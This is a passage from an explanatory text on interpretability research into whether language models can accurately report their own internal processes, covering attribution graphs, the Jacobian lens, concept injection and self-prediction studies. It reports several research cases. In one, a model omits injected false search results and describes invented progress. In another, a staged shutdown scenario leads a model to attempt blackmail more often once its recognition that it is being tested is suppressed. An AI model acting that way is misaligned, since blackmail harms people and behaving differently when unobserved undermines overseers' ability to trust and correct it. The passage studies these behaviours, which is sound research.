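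Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, its explanation repeats a description of addition that it learned. Anyone who had been to school could have given the same explanation without seeing inside the model, much as strangers could predict the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave.

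### A diagnosis that shaped the next question

The same researchers gave the model a medical case. A woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is high, and a blood test shows slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances.

Disturbed vision is a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Neither the prompt nor the model's suggestion named the disease, but the graph included features for it. Features for pregnancy, high blood pressure and the other findings activated the pre-eclampsia features, which activated features for further signs of the disease. The graph also contained weaker features for diseases of the gall bladder and bile ducts.

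The researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features to test whether the unstated diagnosis affected the model's answer. The model then suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the alternative diagnoses. So the candidate diagnosis helped produce the original answer and was not just an association triggered by the case.

If a student asked this model why it wanted to know about the woman's vision, "to check for pre-eclampsia" would be an accurate answer, whereas its explanation of the addition, "I carried the 1", was inaccurate. The model made both the diagnosis and the estimate of size silently, and the graphs don't show which of them it could report.

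### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph describes a second network that stands in for the model. This network imitates the model imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add corrections to make its numbers match the model's. These corrections appear in the graph as unexplained contributions. Two networks can also produce the same numbers through different calculations, as Hoffman's two formulas for a judge's answers did.

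The researchers checked the graph by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, and the model's suggestion changed. But this kind of check covers only the few links that someone chose to test, so most links in a graph have no such support.

The graph also does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on at each point. This selection, which engineers call attention, is sometimes the most interesting part of the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are the ones where it worked.

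Even a complete and faithful graph would not show which steps the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that such graphs can identify what caused an answer, but not which concepts the model is generally able to put into words. They devised a different method to find those concepts.

### The Jacobian lens

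Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They start from the fact that a small change to an activation makes some words more likely and others less likely, both as the next token and later in the text. If strengthening a pattern of numbers makes "spider" more likely across many unrelated texts, the model can use that pattern to keep "spider" ready to say.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated an average one:

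J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t)

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is how much each number in the last-layer activation changes when a number in the layer-ℓ activation changes slightly. The average is over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages.

The researchers could then turn any activation into a list of words:

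lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

Multiplying by J_ℓ converts the activation into the form of a last-layer activation, and "norm" rescales it. The model's own scoring table, W_U, then gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and "softmax" converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The researchers sort the tokens by score and read the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose a model's activation has just two numbers. Each unit of the first adds 3 to the score for "spider" and 1 to the score for "ant", while each unit of the second adds nothing to "spider" and 2 to "ant". If we ignore the rescaling, an activation of (2, 1) gives "spider" a score of 6 and "ant" a score of 4, so "spider" ranks first.

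A pattern may make a word more likely in one passage for a reason specific to that passage. The lens averages over many passages, which keeps only the connections between patterns and words that hold in general. It therefore comes close to detecting what the model can report, whether or not the model is about to say it.

Each token has its own pattern in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean what a model can represent by adding together a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens gives mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through, it gives words related to the task, and in the last few layers it mostly gives the next token.

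The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and it can't hold much at once. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the lens detected only about six of them at any point, and one or two in any single layer. Human short-term memory is similarly small, but a person may not recover a forgotten word, whereas the model can look up anything earlier in its text.

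### Where the model's answer comes from

To test whether reports depend on the J-space, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was prominent in the lens. They then reran the prompt with one change, replacing the pattern for "Soccer" with an equally strong one for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, contrasts the J-space with a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it.

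The method makes a result like this likely, because the lens selects patterns for their effect on what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and made a stricter comparison. They first obtained the model's full pattern for a concept without using the lens. To do this, they recorded the model's activation after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the pattern into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

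The researchers repeated the swap with each part, adjusting both to the same strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the original swaps, which used the lens patterns directly. A concept can be among the five most likely answers without being the one the model gives, so the model may have named the new concept in fewer than 59% of trials.

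The lens splits the model's activity by putting whatever tends to produce words on one side, so that part was likely to do better. The remaining 93% or so could still have affected the answer by another path, but it had little effect. When the researchers swapped this remainder while holding the relevant J-space patterns at their original values, its effect fell to zero. Tests in which they inserted a concept and asked the model what it detected gave a similar result.

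Anthropic also invited comments from outside researchers and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One commenter, Neel Nanda, leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models. He and two junior colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and found that swapping patterns had a weak but positive effect on what the model named.

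### Silent intermediate results

The J-space also holds concepts that the model uses but doesn't output. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal first. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

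The test used 50 questions of this kind, each of which depends on an unstated fact. Replacing that fact changed the answer to match the replacement in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the unstated fact, such as the animal, took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17%. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the pattern for "ant" already contained a little of the pattern for "6", and the researchers were just inserting the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

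Nanda found that evidence persuasive, but in his own test on Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. He suspects that his questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose patterns are closely related.

Arithmetic provides the most detailed example. Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. The calculation requires the numbers in this order, and separate interventions showed that the same depths mattered to it.

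A model that reported "I got 21, then 42, then 49" would accurately describe steps it never wrote down, much like a person who reports the 315 in 17 × 45. The lens shows less about how the model added 4 and 17 to get 21. If Opus 4.5 adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, by combining the sum's rough size with its last digit, then "I carried the 1" would be as wrong here as it was for 36 + 59. The model could report its partial results correctly and still misdescribe how it reached them.

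Nanda's team could not reproduce the arithmetic result on Qwen, or a similar result about planning rhymes in poetry. He thinks his team may have made a mistake, or Qwen may be too weak. So far, the evidence for an ordered series of silent, reportable steps comes only from Anthropic's models.

### Naming a language and writing in it

A model can use one pattern in the J-space to answer several different questions. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" and asked for the country's capital, language and continent, all three answers changed to match. In a wider set of 192 trials, which included months, animals and number words, the swap produced the matching answer in 76, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. Swaps of number words worked least often, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens detects them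 poorly.

But a model also uses information in ways that bypass the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this with short passages whose language was obvious but unstated. They set the model several tasks that depended on the language. While it read each question, they replaced the pattern for the true language with the pattern for another. A Spanish passage gave these results:

| Task | Usual answer | Answer with "Spanish" replaced by "French" |
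|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. When the model had to name the language or answer a question about it, it followed the swap nearly every time. The swap had little effect on its continuations or its ability to detect a change of language.

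The lens detected the name of the language about equally often in all the tasks, including those where replacing it made no difference. A concept can therefore be in the J-space, where the model can report it, without influencing what the model is doing.

A report can be grounded in one part of a model's computation but not in another. After the swap, the model says "French" about a passage that it would continue in Spanish. Its answer is grounded in the J-space, because it changed when the J-space changed, but not in whatever makes the model write Spanish. Without the swap, the model says "Spanish" and writes in Spanish, so a listener would naturally assume the answer describes the state behind the writing.

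Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The researchers made the swap only while the model was reading the question, so the model could still imitate the unaltered Spanish passage. It could also have taken the name of the language from the passage, but it didn't. Still, the comparison would have been fairer if the researchers had also altered the activations for the passage.

### Counting characters without a reportable count

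In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues did intervene throughout the prompt. They used passages with lines of roughly equal length, such as 46 characters. A model that continues such a passage usually breaks its lines at about the same width, so it must keep some record of the line length. The researchers compared this task with two questions about the length. In each case, they replaced any number in the forties in the J-space with the corresponding number in the sixties.

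| Task | Numbers detected by the lens in the prompt | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | none | a line break at about the right width | a line break in the same place |
| Give the number of characters in a line | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | at more than 20 positions | F (for "forty") | S (for "sixty") |

Across 11 passages, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Unlike the name of the language, which had been present but unused, the reportable number was absent while the model placed its line breaks and appeared only when a question required it.

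The question about the first letter is more informative than the other because the model never writes the number in its answer. The count in the J-space therefore can't just be the next word the model is about to write. The model holds the count, finds the first letter of the number's name and writes only that letter.

The same thing happened with grammar. When the researchers asked the model for the next word in a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, but the lens didn't detect the word "adjective" in the passage. The lens did detect it when they asked which part of speech would come next.

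A question can cause a model to form a reportable version of information it had already used in another form. Suppose someone asks a model why it broke a line where it did, and it replies that the lines are about 46 characters long. The reply is true, and line length was the reason for the break. But the model may have placed the break without using the number 46, and formed that number only in response to the question.

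Whether such an answer is grounded in the process depends on how the model forms the number. If it converts the record that placed the break, changing that record would change the answer too. If it counts the characters again, the answer could stay the same, just as Russo's students may have worked their sums again when they could see the problem. The swap altered the reportable number and left the break where it was. To tell which happens, a researcher would have to alter the silent record instead and check whether the number in the answer changed.

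Ericsson and Simon expected people to become unable to report steps they had practised well. This applies only loosely to a language model, even though it has had more practice at continuing text than at anything else. An expert who can no longer report a step once carried it out slowly, with partial results that she could have mentioned. The model, by contrast, may have had no reportable version of the line count until someone asked for it.

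### What the model can do without the J-space

The researchers also tried removing most of the J-space by deleting the ten strongest word patterns at every position in the text, across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for words the model was likely to write next, so that they wouldn't simply remove its answer.

Even when they did this across the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its ability to answer multiple-choice exam questions, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and find answers in a given text. But its accuracy on questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact fell almost to zero. On translation, summaries, analogies and several other tasks, it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5.

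Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the written steps partly replaced the J-space. This fits the evidence from Lanham and others that a model relies on its written reasoning when a problem is too hard to answer in one pass. Some partial results might therefore appear in either the J-space or the written steps, depending on whether the model has room to write.

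Deleting part of the J-space also changes reports that describe feelings. When the researchers did this and asked the model to narrate its stream of consciousness, its prose stayed fluent but became flatter and more mechanical. The same thing happened when the model described another person's experience, such as opening a letter from a long-lost friend. This shows that the model uses that part of the J-space to write in an experiential style, but gives no evidence that the original narration described the model's own state.

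### Things the model could have said

The lens sometimes detects a concept that matters to the answer and that the answer omits. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 searched for recent research on the insides of AI models, and received false results claiming that Anthropic had closed the team that does this work. Its reply didn't mention these results and described invented progress instead. While it was reading them, the lens had shown words such as "fake", "fraud" and "injection". ("Prompt injection" is the practice of hiding instructions or false information in material that a model will read.)

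Another experiment resembles the one in which people defended photographs they had rejected. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply, saying that it preferred the option it had rejected, and let it continue. It argued for that option 88% of the time. When they instead started its reply with a factual mistake or a plainly wrong account of someone else's preference, it nearly always corrected the statement or stopped, and argued for it only 3% of the time.

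Just after the false statement of preference, the lens showed "BUT" in capitals, much more strongly than it did after a true one. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as an internal objection that the model doesn't voice. They may be right, but a list of likely words can't establish whether "BUT" reflects a conflict with the earlier choice or only that a qualification would fit well at that point in an argument. The researchers didn't report deleting the pattern behind "BUT" to see what changed.

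The researchers ran that kind of check on a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. Without intervention, the model wrote in its reasoning in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers deleted patterns for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it called the situation a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

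Nanda cautions that the deletion may have changed the decision partly by keeping those words out of the written reasoning. If so, the model's silent recognition of the test would matter less than the written sentence about it. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

### Whether the reportable part is a single system

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work separately and unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small workspace that all of these systems can read. The speech system is one of them, so people can report what they are conscious of.

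Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They see close parallels with the human workspace in the J-space's limited capacity, its many uses and its absence from routine tasks. But they note that the brain keeps information active by sending signals round in loops, whereas a language model passes each token through its layers once. Contents also appear in the human workspace all at once or not at all, which the first version of the study hadn't shown for the J-space.

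Anthropic's researchers then added an experiment that gave the model a blend of two country names. The early layers represented both countries in proportion to the blend, but from about 38% of the way through its layers, the model represented only one country or the other. The exchange improved the study, but it also meant that Dehaene and Naccache were commenting on their own theory and on work they had helped shape.

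They relate the J-space to Ericsson and Simon's view that people can observe mainly the slow, step-by-step part of their thinking, and to the reasons people invent for the rest. They suspect that language models have the same division, and cite the model's false account of how it does addition as an example, but they say the evidence isn't yet sufficient.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, doubt that the results establish a unified workspace. They accept that the model can report some of its representations and use them flexibly. But the lens would pick out any pattern that strongly affects later words, so the patterns it finds might have little else in common and might affect the model's answers through separate mechanisms. More evidence that the contents of the J-space compete for entry and influence one another would help settle the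 question.

If reportable concepts belong to one system, evidence that a model correctly reports its partial results in arithmetic is some reason to expect the same in diagnosis. If they merely share a connection to words, researchers would have to test each kind of report separately.

### Limits of the lens

Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define a task as automatic if a model can do it without the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would be circular. Ericsson and Simon faced the same objection over "heeded" information. The exam questions show the difficulty, since few people would call answering them automatic. The experiments with language and line length are more convincing because the researchers chose tasks that already seemed routine and predicted the result.

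If a concept doesn't appear in the lens, that is weak evidence that the model isn't using it, because the model may be using it outside the J-space or the lens may have missed it. In the early layers, the researchers can't tell whether the model holds nothing it could put into words or holds such content in a form the lens can't read. At some positions in later layers, they couldn't make sense of the lens's top-ranked words.

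Much of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's studies of its own products, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic has released code for applying the lens to open-weight models, and Nanda's team found that this took little compute or effort. The team's results on one such model were mixed, which is why outside tests are needed.

The basic version of the lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, so the reader has to realise that they belong together. The researchers have begun to extend the method to longer phrases. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into whole sentences, can express more, but they take more resources to build and their output may include made-up details.

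Even a list of the right words doesn't show how the model relates them. Suppose the lens showed "rash", "pain", "shingles" and "allergy" while a model was diagnosing a patient. The list wouldn't show whether the model had treated the pain as evidence for shingles or against an allergy, or whether the pain had affected the diagnosis at all. To find out, a researcher would have to change the pattern for "pain" and see whether the diagnosis changed.

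## Whether a language model can detect its own internal states

A researcher can test whether a model's reports about its internal state are grounded in that state by adding a concept to its activations and asking whether it detects anything. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, calls this concept injection. Gurnee and colleagues apply the same logic when they swap J-space patterns.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

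For a concept such as "bread", Lindsey's procedure has five steps:

1. Obtain the model's pattern for "bread" at one layer, in the way Gurnee and colleagues did, by subtracting its average activation for other words. The result is the concept vector.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials.
3. Add the concept vector to the activations at that layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply.
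4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. Run other trials without an injection and count the false alarms.

The third step is a simple sum:

new activation = old activation + (strength × concept vector)

Lindsey tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. When the injection was weak, Claude Opus 4.1 usually reported nothing. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best, and about equally well. When the injection was too strong, the concept dominated the reply. With "dust", for example, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one.

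Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4 did about as well, and seven older or smaller Claude models did worse. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never claimed to detect one. The 20% may be slightly too high because it is the best result from many settings, each with only 50 trials, but a reworded question gave a similar 18%.

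A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting something before mentioning the injected concept. In one failed trial, Opus 4.1 denied any injection, wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then said it had detected an injected thought. By then it could have inferred the injection from its own sentence. If the model reports the injection first, its text contains no such clue, so the report meets Lindsey's internality criterion. *Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a stricter setup, in which the model writes nothing while the injection is active.

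Naming the concept is weaker evidence of introspection than detecting the injection, because a concept vector makes the model more likely to say that word anyway. A model with an injected "love" vector might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having detected anything about its own state. But a "bread" vector has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so the main evidence for introspection is the model's yes-or-no answer about whether a concept was injected.

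### Whether injection simply makes a model say yes

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to them more often. But in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injection made a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, about equally more likely to say yes whether the question was about an injected thought or a plain fact, so its yes-or-no answers can't show that it detected anything. On tasks where a tendency to say yes gave no advantage, models with at least 2 to 3 billion parameters still did better than chance.

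Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models. The models showed little general tendency to say yes, but a stronger one when the question resembled the original. At one setting, Qwen3-235B said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thought more often than it made either of these claims. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, so its answers there are poor evidence of detection.

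The table includes results for a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored.

| Model | Claimed an injection when there was one | Claimed it and named the concept | Claimed an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
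| Gemma 3 27B, strength 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B before assistant training | about 40% | | 42.3% |

Before its developers trained it as an assistant, Gemma (last row) claimed an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. With that many false alarms, its answers could not show whether an injection had occurred. The two largest models gave no false alarms, but they were tested on few trials, and a model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% could still give none in 30.

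Macar and colleagues also tested whether detection depends on a single direction in the activations that pushes the model towards "yes". If it did, adding a vector and subtracting the same vector could not both make the model report an injection. For 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tried, the model reported an injection both when they added the difference between the two concepts' vectors and when they subtracted it. They traced detection to features that respond to an unusual activation and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no".

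Training also affects how often a model reports what it detects. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found that even when their models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" far more than when there was no injection, so a denial is weak evidence that the model registered nothing.

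### Something unusual, or this concept?

Qwen3-235B often detected that a concept had been injected but named the wrong one, and 75% of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Llama's most frequent wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should tend to be related to it, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

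On this view, a model names the right concept because the injected vector makes it likely to say that word. Two other results support this. Models named the concept much less often when the injection stopped before the reply began. Placing the word in the model's earlier text made the model much better at naming the concept, but only somewhat better at detecting the injection.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice an effect and then supply a plausible cause. The comparison fits the wrong guesses well. It is less certain to fit the correct ones, since either the push towards a word or some real access to the concept would produce the right name.

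Models can sometimes also report where a concept was injected. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions or not at all, and asked the model which position had changed. In three model families, they found one group of components that affects whether the model reports a change and another, in a later layer, that helps select the position. A general tendency to say yes can't explain a correct choice of position, although a model could locate an unusual activation without identifying what it represents.

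### A prompt that imitates an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that Lindsey's design cannot separate two claims, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual", because both are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every reply.

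When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection in 10.9% of real injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials. It never reported one in trials with neither injection nor gaslighting. This strongly supports the objection, though the model had no better way to report that someone had tampered with its prompt.

Singh and colleagues then offered prompt manipulation as a third answer. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B responded as follows:

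| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

They count this as a failure because, after a real injection, the model chose the two kinds of tampering about equally often. But it answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers contained some information about which had occurred. It also missed most of the manipulated prompts, which is unexpected if it detects anything unusual. With the main wording of the question, it performed near chance.

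The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B detected injections best at layer 2, close to the input, whereas Lindsey got the best results by injecting about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1. Injecting that early may affect the model much as different words in the prompt would. Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations.

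Their other objection would apply even to a model that passed. They reserve "introspection" in the strong sense for a report that comes from a representation of the model's own state as a state. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its numbers exceed a threshold could produce accurate, grounded and internal reports, yet it would monitor itself only as a thermostat monitors a room. Lindsey had proposed a similar requirement and acknowledged having only indirect evidence for it.

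The dispute is therefore partly about terminology. A simple alarm that signals a change in a model's state could still be useful. But Singh and colleagues are right that a high detection rate can't show how the alarm works. Macar and colleagues' study of the mechanism is closer to the kind of evidence Singh and colleagues ask for.

### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does

Researchers can also test for privileged access without altering any activations. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the same data to predict the first model's behaviour. The first model made better predictions, which suggests that it used information the second one lacked.

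Singh and colleagues point out that the model could have succeeded by simulation. To predict whether its answer to a question would be cautious, it could work out the answer internally and check. A person can predict what she would say about a film in the same way, without knowing why she would say it. The first model has a real advantage because the second can't simulate it as well, but the advantage is in predicting what the first model would answer, not how it would reach the answer.

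In 2025, Song, Hu and Mahowald tested models' knowledge of language and found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves once the researchers accounted for similarity between models. In Lindsey's summary of their argument, a model predicts another model better the more alike the two are, and it is most like itself. Lindsey accepts that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, but he calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to current internal states.

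Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, examined a claim that a model can report its own temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely tokens. A high temperature tends to make text visibly erratic. The researchers asked models to write a sentence and judge whether the temperature was high or low, then asked other models to judge it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models' reports followed the style of the sentence and not the actual temperature, and models judged their own sentences no more accurately than other models did.

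Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in a study by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). That study sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations while it read them. The model saw some labelled sentences and then labelled others correctly. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier with access only to the words could do as well. When they made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of a sentence no longer helped, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) has since expressed the distinction between clues in the input and access to internal states as a quantity that researchers can estimate.

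More recent comparisons disagree:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even when the other models were stronger.
- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model did no better than the other model trained on the same data.
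- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour. Their predictions correlated 0.19 with what they went on to do, compared with 0.28 for an outside model that read the same record.

The first result is the most favourable to privileged access, but the models it compared came from different families. Even without observing its own process, a model may explain itself better than a dissimilar model can, so Song, Hu and Mahowald's explanation remains possible. The other two results concern particular models and kinds of prediction, so they don't rule out privileged access in other cases. Together, the studies give little reason to assume that a model is the best authority on its own behaviour.

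### Changing the words around a task

Concept injection changes a model's internal state without changing the text it reads. Szeider did roughly the reverse with a method he calls semantic invariance testing, which changes what a model reads but not its situation. A faithful report about the situation should stay the same when the wording changes in a way that makes no practical difference.

Four models tried to submit data to a system that rejected each attempt for a different reason. At each step, they rated their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). Some runs included a tool that supposedly reset the model's "internal processing state" and relieved strain, but it only returned a message. Other runs had a neutral tool for checking the system's status. The table shows how the average rating changed from the step where a model used the tool to the next step.

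| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

No model completed the task. For GPT-5.1, the difference between the two tools could easily be due to chance. When Szeider told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should report only on their progress, Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell after a reset, while Opus never used the tool.

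The models chose when to use each tool, so if they tended to reset when their ratings were unusually high, some of the fall in ratings might have happened anyway. The neutral tool is a partial check on this, but Opus used it only ten times. Szeider also tried to separate the effect of the tool's description from that of its message, and found that the description mattered more. However, the supposedly neutral message still told the model that its state had been reset.

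Szeider gives two possible explanations. The models may have written whatever fitted a story about relief, which would make their reports unfaithful. Or the description may have changed their internal state, and they reported that change correctly, as a patient may truthfully report less pain after a sugar pill. His experiment keeps the functional state of the task fixed, but the models' activations must have changed at least somewhat because the text did. Deciding between the explanations would require measuring or altering those activations. Under either explanation, a lower distress rating does not indicate that the task is going better.

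### From a planted state to an account of an answer

Lindsey's experiment and its replications give good evidence that some models' reports can depend on their internal states. But reporting whether a thought has been injected is much easier than reporting how an answer was reached, which requires a model to identify which states led to the answer and how they were connected. Claude 3.5 Haiku misreported that connection when it said it had carried the 1 while adding 36 and 59.

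An injected concept is also unusually easy to notice, because it is unrelated to the conversation and the model has been told to look for it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies to an injection suggested awareness of the concept. If a model were diagnosing shingles, the thought of shingles would fit the conversation. A mechanism that responds to things out of place would not detect that thought, even if it had led to the diagnosis.

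In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model's reply could reflect its internal state and still be wrong about how an answer was produced. He asked Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations for the original sentence, the model more often claimed to have meant the word. Injecting a different concept did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the answer.

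The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's claim about its intention depended on its earlier activations. But the model also invented an explanation of why bread had come to mind, when in fact Lindsey had injected the concept.

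## Training systems to put their internal processes into words

A developer could teach a language model to describe its own process accurately by training it on correct descriptions, but nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to show which descriptions are correct. Some researchers avoid this problem by giving a model reasons they chose themselves, so they know which descriptions are correct. Others train one network to translate activations into English and a second to translate the English back into activations.

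### Giving a model known cue weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

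score = (weight 1 × attribute 1) + … + (weight 5 × attribute 5)

Each attribute is rescaled to a common range, here 0 to 1. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −60 for ceiling height and +20 for quiet, and the condos are otherwise identical. A condo with the highest ceiling and the noisiest street scores −60, and one with the lowest ceiling and the quietest street scores 20, so he chooses the second.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 50 choices per character, without showing it the weights. They then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model had learned, as in policy capturing. The estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had set.

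In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice and state how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without saying which option they would pick. The conversations therefore contained none of the models' own choices from which they could infer the weights.

| Correlation between stated weights and weights estimated from choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
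| Reports from the original models, compared with the trained models' weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

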